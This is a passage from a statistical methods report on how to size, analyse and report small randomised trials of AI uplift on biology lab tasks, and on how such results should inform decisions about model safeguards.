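The burden of proof affects the decision only when a trial doesn't settle whether uplift is above or below the threshold. In that case, the developer must add safeguards if it has to show that uplift is below the threshold, but can leave them off if a regulator has to show that uplift is above it.

In the ten-person Los Alamos pilot, the probability that AI at least doubled the success rate was 53% with uniform priors, so the pilot did not settle whether uplift reached a threshold of 2. Safeguards would therefore be required if the developer bore the burden of proof, but not otherwise. A developer with that burden has a reason to pay for a larger trial, while one without it can benefit from a trial too small to show anything.

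*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) places the burden of proof on researchers who claim a new effect of AI. It recommends that they first obtain a P value below 0.005, because false positives would set bad precedents in a young field. Active Site's trial had only nine successes on the core sequence, so it could have met that standard only if all nine had been in the LLM arm (my calculation).

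Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials to have at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, and give a fivefold ratio as an example. After a non-significant result, they want researchers to test whether the effect lies within limits set in advance. For uplift, the upper limit matters, and passing that part of the test at the 5% level is the same as having a one-sided 95% upper confidence bound below that limit.

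The strict standard is reasonable for a scientific claim that AI improves people's work, but failing to meet it is a poor reason to omit safeguards. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* also argues that studies of uplift risk can't rely on traditional statistical significance. However, a trial designed around the example of a fivefold ratio may not settle whether uplift exceeds a threshold of 2 or 3.

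### The cost-loss rule

The burden of proof is a crude way to account for the stakes. A more direct way is to compare the cost of safeguards with the loss they would prevent. Let C be the cost of adding safeguards, L the loss they would prevent if uplift is above the threshold, and p the exceedance probability. Assume for now that safeguards prevent nothing if uplift is below the threshold.

- With safeguards, the developer or society pays C whatever the true uplift.
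- Without them, the expected loss is p × L.

Adding safeguards is cheaper when p × L is greater than C, or

p > C / L

If the safeguards would prevent a loss 50 times their cost, C, the rule is to add them whenever the probability that uplift exceeds the threshold is above 2%. C includes lost revenue and inconvenience to legitimate users, as well as the expense of building the safeguards.

The rule also shows what each burden of proof assumes about the cost of safeguards relative to the loss they would prevent. Requiring the developer to show that the upper 95% bound is below the threshold means adding safeguards whenever p is above 5%, which is right if they would prevent a loss 20 times their cost. Requiring a regulator to show that the lower 95% bound is above the threshold means adding them only when p is above 95%, which makes sense only if they cost nearly as much as the loss they would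 prevent.

The table applies a ratio of 1 to 50 to the new-task posterior. The last two columns include a bias term with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale, to allow for differences between the trial and the case of concern.

| Threshold (own arithmetic) | Exceedance probability, no bias | Add safeguards? | Exceedance probability, with bias | Add safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | Yes | 24% | Yes |
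| 3 | 0.9% | No | 7% | Yes |
| 5 | Under 0.01% | No | 0.6% | No |

At a threshold of 3, the decision depends on whether the analyst includes the bias term, even though the data and the median ratio are the same in both analyses.

### When harm grows with uplift

With a threshold of 3, the cost-loss rule assigns no loss to a ratio of 2.9 and the same loss to ratios of 3.1 and 30. It also used the same loss at all three thresholds, although a fivefold uplift would presumably do more harm than a threefold one. A better calculation multiplies the loss at each level of uplift by the probability of that level and adds up the results. Safeguards are worthwhile if this total, the expected loss, exceeds their cost.

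Here the cost of safeguards is 1 and the losses are invented:

| True risk ratio (own arithmetic) | Loss prevented | Probability, no bias | Expected loss, no bias | Probability, with bias | Expected loss, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0 | 87% | 0 | 76% | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 | 12% | 0.24 | 17% | 0.35 |
| 3 to 5 | 50 | 0.9% | 0.43 | 6% | 3.1 |
| Above 5 | 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.04 | 0.6% | 6.4 |
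| Total | | | 0.7 | | 9.8 |

Including the bias term raises the expected loss from less than the cost of safeguards to almost ten times that cost, with about two-thirds of the loss coming from ratios above 5. Under the simple rule, safeguards were unnecessary at that threshold.

The result depends heavily on the far tail of the posterior, which the trial data barely constrain. The 0.004% comes from assuming that the log ratio is normally distributed. A t-distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same centre and scale has heavier tails, and would make it about 0.5%. That change alone would raise the expected loss without the bias term from 0.7 to more than 5. Analysts should therefore try more than one tail shape when they think extreme uplift would be catastrophic.

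The tail matters much less if harm rises in proportion to the number of extra successes, because expected harm then depends on the mean ratio minus 1. For this posterior, adding the bias term raises that quantity from 0.46 to 0.59, or by about a quarter, while the probability that the ratio exceeds 3 rises roughly eightfold. Choosing between a threshold and an expected-loss calculation therefore requires a judgment about how quickly harm grows.

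### Bounds that don't match the threshold

Either rule can give the wrong answer if the bound and the threshold describe different things.

The new-task posterior gives a 0.9% probability of a ratio above 3, but only for a single task. If a policy's threshold of 3 applies to a three-step workflow and each step has an independent effect, the gains compound and the probability is above 40%. The results from the nine people who completed the core sequence are more direct evidence. With uniform priors, they give a 1.6% probability of a ratio above 3 for the whole sequence. At a cost-to-loss ratio of 1 to 50, safeguards are required when the probability exceeds 2%, so the core-sequence estimate falls just below the cutoff and the compounded estimate is far above it. Even a bound on a whole workflow covers only that workflow. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no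 uplift on one route to a harmful outcome doesn't rule it out on routes that researchers didn't study.

**A ratio or a difference.** Suppose one policy has a threshold of a threefold ratio and another has a threshold of 15 percentage points. In the Active Site trial, the one-sided 95% upper bounds were:

| Task | Ratio bound | Threshold of 3 | Difference bound | Threshold of 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
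| Cell culture | 1.5 | Ruled out | 26 points | Undecided |
| RNA quantification | 3.7 | Undecided | 11 points | Ruled out |

The verdicts on the two tasks are reversed. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio because it has no units and can be compared between tasks, but this does not make the verdicts comparable. They also propose the highest level of scrutiny when the baseline is zero and the ratio is infinite, reasoning that the AI has then made an impossible task possible. In a small trial, an observed baseline of zero may be due to chance. If the true baseline is 6.6%, an internet arm of ten people will have no successes about half the time.

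Suppose a developer adjusts a model slightly after each failed trial and tests it again, while the true ratio stays exactly at the threshold. Each trial has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%.

Combining the results removes most of this advantage. Suppose four trials each estimate a ratio of 3, a fifth estimates 1.7, and all have a standard error of 0.32 on the log scale. With a flat prior, the fifth trial alone has a one-sided 95% upper bound of 2.9, so that version passes a threshold of 3. If the five versions are similar enough to share one ratio, the combined upper bound is 3.4 and they all fail. Combining the results works only if the developer reports every trial, including those it stopped early. When a new model is substantially different, the analyst can partially pool the results instead.

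A change in scoring can also move a result across a threshold. In the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 has a ratio of 2.1 on Anthropic's written planning task in one system card and 1.5 in the next, which used an updated rubric. A threshold of 2 would fall between these figures. There is no sign that Anthropic changed the rubric to get below a threshold, but this shows why developers should fix the scoring when they set the threshold.

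Risk accumulates across models even when each one passes honestly. If ten models each pass with an independent 5% probability of being above the threshold, there is a 40% chance that at least one is above it. Total risk can also grow if the baseline shifts. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let risk grow exponentially.

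### A fixed 95% bound or explicit costs

A fixed 95% bound has the advantage of being simple. Anyone can check whether 2.4 is below 3 without estimating the loss from a catastrophe. If developers could set the cost-to-loss ratio themselves, they could pick one that gives the result they want. With the bias term, the probability of an uplift ratio above 3 is 7%, so a developer could avoid safeguards by claiming that the loss they would prevent is only ten times their cost.

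The objection to always using 95% is that the figure has no connection to the stakes. The same percentage would apply to a model that might help people cheat in exams and to one that might help them cause an epidemic. Defenders can reply that the threshold already reflects the stakes, because it can be set lower for a more dangerous capability. But the threshold only sets how much uplift is acceptable, and the acceptable risk of being wrong depends on the percentage. Lowering the threshold can make up for a badly chosen percentage in one trial, but a trial with different precision would need a different adjustment.

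A fixed percentage also doesn't fully prevent manipulation, because a developer can still choose a sceptical prior, leave out the bias term or report a single task in place of the workflow. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, the FDA's 2026 draft guidance allows drug companies to set success criteria in three ways: by calibrating them to a false-positive rate, by using posterior probabilities directly, or by weighing benefits and risks. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that departing from the usual error-rate targets may be appropriate if the company and the FDA agree.

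A regulator could keep most of the simplicity by publicly setting the cost-to-loss ratio before any trial and converting it to a percentage. A ratio of 1 to 50 becomes a one-sided 98% bound. For the new-task posterior, that bound is 2.7 without the bias term and 4.0 with it, so comparing it with a threshold of 3 gives the same decisions as before. Developers would have one number to meet, and critics could dispute the assumption behind it.

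### When another trial is worth its cost

After an undecided result, another trial is valuable for the decision only if it could change that decision. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 3, a cost-to-loss ratio of 1 to 50 and the bias term included, the current decision is to add safeguards at a cost of C. If researchers could learn the exact uplift of concern, there would be a 93% chance that they would find safeguards unnecessary, so the information would be worth 0.93 × C. It could never be worth more than C for this decision, because the developer can always add the safeguards without running a trial.

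A real trial would be worth much less, because even an infinitely large repeat of the Active Site trial would not reduce the uncertainty in the bias term.

| What researchers learn exactly (own arithmetic) | Value, as a share of the cost of safeguards |
|---|---|
| The uplift of concern | 93% |
| How the trial's ratio differs from the uplift of concern | 49% |
| The ratio in the trial | 28% |

Testing how well the trial's result carries over, for instance to practised users or newer models, would help this decision more than repeating the trial with more people. The developer could do without safeguards only if the repeat put the ratio below about 1.3, which has a 43% chance. At a threshold of 2, the repeat would have to put the ratio below about 0.9, which has only an 8% chance.

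Delay reduces the trial's value further. If the decision matters for 18 months and the trial takes 12, only a third of the possible savings remain, and 28% of the cost of safeguards becomes about 9%. The developer also has to decide whether to use safeguards during the trial. Leaving them off means accepting the expected loss for that period, so this decision should follow the same rule as any other. The FDA's two-stage approach to diabetes drugs depended on being able to act on later results, which a developer can't do once a model's weights are public.

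A trial can still be worth more than these figures suggest if its results inform decisions about several models. But one expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that researchers can't rerun an uplift trial on a new model as they would a benchmark, because they have to recruit new participants. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting each new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and keeping human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift is above a threshold. So far, however, their review of published studies contains only nine numerical uplift ratios, from different tasks and kinds of participants, which is too few to fit a reliable statistical model with several benchmarks.

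## Planning and reporting a small uplift trial

A team planning another trial first has to choose how many people to recruit. The usual method, which Active Site followed, is to assume an effect and recruit enough people to detect it with high power. *A sample size planning approach* warns that the assumed effect is so subjective that researchers may choose one that justifies the number of participants they can afford.

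The alternative is to plan for precision. *Planning Study Size Based on Precision Rather Than Power* (2018) gives formulas for the sample size needed to get a confidence interval of a desired width. The two methods can give very different sample sizes. In an example from *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 63 people per group, but estimating a difference to within a fifth of a standard deviation takes 193.

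### Sizing a trial for its bound

For an uplift trial, the useful target is an upper bound below the uplift threshold. Suppose each arm has n people, the baseline is p₀, the success rate in the LLM arm is p₁ and the true risk ratio is R. The standard error of the log ratio is then √(V/n), where

V = (1 − p₀)/p₀ + (1 − p₁)/p₁

On the log scale, the top of the 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors above the estimate. The estimate falls below ln R in about half of trials, so the top falls below a threshold T about half the time if

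ln R + 1.96 √(V/n) = ln T

For a better chance than half, the trial needs room for an unluckily high estimate, which adds z standard errors to the left side. Solving for n gives

n = V × [(1.96 + z) / ln(T/R)]²

where z is 0 for a 50% chance and 0.84 for an 80% chance. If AI has no effect and the baseline is 6%, V is 2 × 0.94/0.06, or 31.3. For a threshold of 2, the squared term is 8.0 with a 50% chance and 16.3 with an 80% chance, so the trial needs about 250 or 510 people per arm.

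| Baseline (own arithmetic) | True ratio | Target for the top of the 95% interval | People per arm, 50% chance | People per arm, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | Below 2 | 1,580 | 3,230 |
| 6% | 1 | Below 2 | 250 | 510 |
| 6% | 1 | Below 3 | 100 | 200 |
| 6% | 1.4 | Below 2 | 800 | 1,640 |
| 55% | 1 | Below 2 | 13 | 27 |
| 55% | 1 | Below 1.25 | 130 | 260 |

If AI helps a little, ruling out a doubling becomes much harder. With a true ratio of 1.4, a trial needs more than three times as many people as it would if AI had no effect. A team that expects some uplift should choose a sample size that assumes a ratio of 1.4, or accept that the trial probably won't show whether the true ratio is below 2.

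A 50% chance of success is too low for an expensive trial. *Holding onto power* (Metcalfe, 2011) shows that planning for the width of an interval is much the same as an ordinary power calculation, but without the multiplier that raises the chance of success above 50%. That multiplier accounts for the increase from 250 to 510.

For a one-sided 95% bound, 1.645 replaces 1.96, and the two figures fall to about 180 and 400. A stronger prior would reduce them further but can make the target meaningless. For example, the sceptical prior used earlier has 95% of its probability between 0.5 and 2, so its interval meets the target without any trial data.

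### Small counts and wrong baselines

The formula is approximate and works badly when either arm has few successes. With 47 people per arm and a 6% baseline, it gives a 50% chance of ruling out a fivefold ratio. But about 5% of such trials would have no successes in the internet arm, which would leave the standard error undefined.

At a baseline success rate of 55%, the figure of 13 people per arm is nearly meaningless, because the risk ratio can't exceed 1.82. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* uses this same baseline to warn researchers against planning for a ratio of 2. If seven of the 13 people in each arm succeeded, the formula would put the top of the interval at 2.04, which is impossible at that baseline. A target of 1.25 would be informative, but it needs ten times as many people.

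Simulation is safer. The team assumes a baseline and a true ratio, generates several thousand trials, computes the bound for each with the planned prior and counts how many bounds fall below the threshold. It should do this for several baselines, since the baseline is the input planners are most likely to get wrong. At the 18.8% baseline that Hong and colleagues expected, about 70 people per arm would have given a 50% chance of an interval ending below 2. At the 6.6% they observed, a trial of their size would typically produce an interval ending at about 3.3 if AI had no effect. Their interval ended at 2.62 because the LLM arm happened to do slightly worse.

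Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to estimate the baseline. A team could also recruit in batches until the two arms together reach a planned number of successes. For a threshold of 2 and a low baseline, the team would need about 30 successes for a 50% chance and 60 for an 80% chance. The combined total does not show which arm is ahead, so the team can monitor it without seeing the effect.

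### Measuring progress as well as completion

A trial can also get more information from each participant by using an ordinal outcome, which records how far each person got. A pass-or-fail outcome counts someone who never started a task the same as someone who failed at the last step.

Hong and colleagues divided molecular cloning into seven steps and cell culture, virus production and RNA quantification into five each, from starting the task to completing it. For each task, they fitted a proportional-odds model to the furthest step that each participant reached. The model is

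ln[P(reaching step k) / P(not reaching step k)] = a_k + b × z

where z is 1 in the LLM arm and 0 in the internet arm. Each step has its own a_k, because fewer people reach the later ones. The AI effect b is the same for every step, so the model assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting as far as the second step by the same amount as the odds of finishing.

That assumption makes the model much more precise. For a small effect and equal arms, the information about b is proportional to 1 − Σq³, where the q are the shares of participants who stop at each point. If 6% pass and 94% fail, this is 0.17. If the 94% are instead divided into groups of 50%, 20%, 14% and 10% by how far they got, it is 0.86, so the same participants provide about five times as much information (own arithmetic).

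In the Active Site results, the LLM arm led on 21 of the 22 steps, and the probability that AI helped people progress ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because neither the steps nor the tasks are independent. Everyone who reaches a late step also counts at the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist. If AI made no difference, one arm or the other would therefore lead on at least 21 steps more often than the about once in 90,000 trials expected with independent steps. The results for the four tasks also overlap, because they come from the same people.

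The count also depends on how the team defines the steps. Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17. The trial's registered milestones, one partial success for each task, show a less consistent lead:

| Task | Reached milestone, internet arm | Reached milestone, LLM arm | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% | 1.17 (0.95 to 1.46) |
| Molecular cloning | 23.7% | 28.6% | 1.21 (0.71 to 2.06) |
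| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% | 0.99 (0.44 to 2.19) |
| RNA quantification | 9.2% | 18.2% | 1.97 (0.87 to 4.55) |

The 22 steps do not include the virus production milestone and use a lower pass mark at that point. An ordinal scale needs steps that people must pass in order, and the milestone was not really an intermediate step, since 14 people in the LLM arm succeeded at the task but only ten reached the milestone.

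Molecular cloning shows that more progress need not mean more completions. In the LLM arm, 22 people reached the milestone and 12 finished, compared with 18 and 14 in the internet arm. The odds ratio is therefore about 1.3 at the milestone and 0.8 at completion, but the model assumes it is the same at both. The difference could be due to chance. If the 26 people who finished were a random selection of the 40 who reached the milestone, 12 or fewer would come from the LLM arm about 11% of the time (own arithmetic).

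AI may also plausibly help most at the beginning. People in the LLM arm submitted their first requests for cloning materials sooner than people in the internet arm, but requested the correct materials at similar rates. A proportional-odds model would predict more completions from a large early lead even if AI did nothing for the last step. Researchers should check the odds ratio at each step and not report a bound on progress as a bound on completion.

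Time to success is another informative outcome, especially when most people eventually pass. The micropipetting risk ratio was only 1.05, but the median time to success was 2.0 days in the LLM arm and 3.1 in the internet arm. Comparing the two time curves gave P = 0.016, while comparing average times gave P = 0.36. Because the choice of analysis can change the result this much, the team should make it in advance.

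### The dispute over statistical power

The Los Alamos team argues in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that uplift studies should not seek statistical power. In its view, formal hypothesis tests do not make sense because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. It wants studies to describe how AI changes what people do. Researchers would split a task into segments that participants can attempt even after failing an earlier one, record the number and type of mistakes in each, and observe how people use the AI.

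In the team's preparatory work, volunteers first used a version of ChatGPT with audio and video, which often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Success counts alone would not have revealed this problem. Based on such observations, the team suggested a possible safeguard in which models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

As a rule of thumb, the team also suggests sizing the LLM arm by dividing 1 by the probability that a malicious user would give up on the AI after a failed attempt. If that probability is 1%, the arm needs about 100 people. The team chose this rule because it wants to detect uplift that happens about 1% of the time. But 100 people give only a 63% chance of seeing even one such case, and a 95% chance requires about 300 (own arithmetic). The rule also doesn't account for the internet arm, so it can't show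 whether the AI caused the success.

The main reply is that policymakers need to know how large the uplift is. The Los Alamos team says uplift studies do not currently feed into "go/no-go" decisions, but Anthropic had already used one in deciding whether Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards. A description of mistakes could not replace the figures in METR's example or in Parry and colleagues' survey. METR gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a future result that could inform policy, and the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed based their estimates of added outbreak risk on a fivefold ratio.

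The objection to hypothesis tests is good, but it doesn't apply to estimating an effect with an interval, because differences between people widen the interval without making the average effect meaningless. The Los Alamos team accepts that larger studies are better, all else being equal, and that measuring the size of uplift would take more participants. The kind of descriptive data it collected is still worth collecting in any trial, because it helps researchers judge whether a newer model has fixed the problems that held people back.

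The team's advice on choosing tasks conflicts with sizing a trial for a ratio bound. The team prefers tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI, because they make uplift easy to see. But such a low baseline makes it hard to get a tight upper bound on the ratio. If nobody succeeded in either arm of a trial with 76 people per arm, the one-sided 95% upper bound would be about 19 for the ratio but only about 3 percentage points for the difference (own arithmetic, uniform priors). Researchers who use very hard tasks should therefore plan for a bound on the difference.

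METR considers skilled staff, rather than money, the main constraint on larger trials. It puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million. Most of the costs are fixed, and adding another AI model is straightforward once a team has recruited its participants.

### What the guidelines ask for

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has 33 guidelines for designing and reporting uplift trials. For analysis and reporting, it asks researchers to:

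- choose one primary outcome, and the smallest effect that would matter in practice, before collecting data;
- register the protocol and explain any departure from it;
- report effects in their original units and in standardised form, with 95% confidence intervals and exact P values;
- describe the strength of evidence by degrees, instead of calling results significant or non-significant;
- consider equivalence testing when they expect little or no effect;
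- test whether the conclusions survive other reasonable analyses, and report all of those analyses;
- share data and code so that others can combine trials.

These recommendations suit a trial that aims to bound uplift, but the guidelines' P value threshold of 0.005 does not. That threshold would have raised the number of people Active Site needed per arm from about 75 to 130 at the success rates it planned for (our calculation, using the same one-sided test and 90% power).

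None of the 33 guidelines covers the choice of a prior. The guidelines are also new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves trials.

Medicine has older standards that uplift researchers can adopt. The CONSORT checklist covers reporting results, including how the researchers chose the sample size, and SPIRIT covers the protocol. The ICH E9 guideline on trial statistics has an addendum on estimands, which says researchers should state how they handle events such as dropouts. Hong and colleagues followed the addendum. They counted dropouts as failures when measuring completion, but for time to success they estimated what would have happened if those people had stayed. Both choices are legitimate, but they define different effects.

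### What to report

For a small uplift trial, readers need at least the following to interpret a bound or calculate their own:

- The number of successes and participants in each arm, including everyone whom the team randomised.
- The estimand, including how the analysis treats dropouts.
- The baseline success rate, with its own interval.
- The risk ratio and the risk difference, with intervals and the method used for each.
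- The prior, and the bound under at least one more sceptical and one less sceptical alternative.
- The share of the posterior below the bound, and whether the bound is one-sided or the top of a two-sided interval.
- Exceedance probabilities for several values, including any policy threshold.
- What the team registered and when, with all later changes. Hong and colleagues, for example, first registered a test that needs larger counts, then replaced it before they knew who was in which arm.
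- The names and versions of the models, the dates when participants could use them, and whether safeguards were on.

The example paragraph below applies this list to Active Site's primary outcome. Its Bayesian figures come from the calculations in this report's earlier sections, not from the published analysis.

> Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 novices took part in a randomised trial of AI assistance with laboratory work. The primary outcome was completion of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, with dropouts counted as failures. Four of 77 people (5.2%) with LLMs and the internet completed all three tasks, compared with five of 76 (6.6%, 95% Wilson interval 2.8% to 14.5%) with the internet alone. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% Koopman interval 0.24 to 2.62) and the risk difference was −1.4 percentage points (95% Newcombe interval −9.9 to 6.9). With uniform priors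 on the two success rates, the one-sided 95% credible upper bound was 2.2 for the ratio and 5.2 points for the difference. The ratio bound was 1.6 with a sceptical prior and 3.0 with a prior from forecasts, weighted as 50 participants per arm. With uniform priors, the probability was 36% that LLM access increased the success rate, 7% that it more than doubled it, and 1.6% that it more than tripled it. The trial therefore does not show that LLMs had no effect. The team registered the design and primary outcome before participants started. It registered the analysis plan later, replaced the registered z-test with Fisher's exact test, and lowered the pass mark for virus production, all before unblinding. The Bayesian analysis was post hoc. Throughout the trial, the LLM group could use Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4-series models. They could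 also use GPT-5 from 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 from 18 August. All models ran without safety classifiers.

Even a one-sentence summary should include the prior and the baseline: "With uniform priors, there is a 95% probability that access to mid-2025 LLMs multiplied novices' completion rate by less than 2.2, from an observed baseline of 6.6%."
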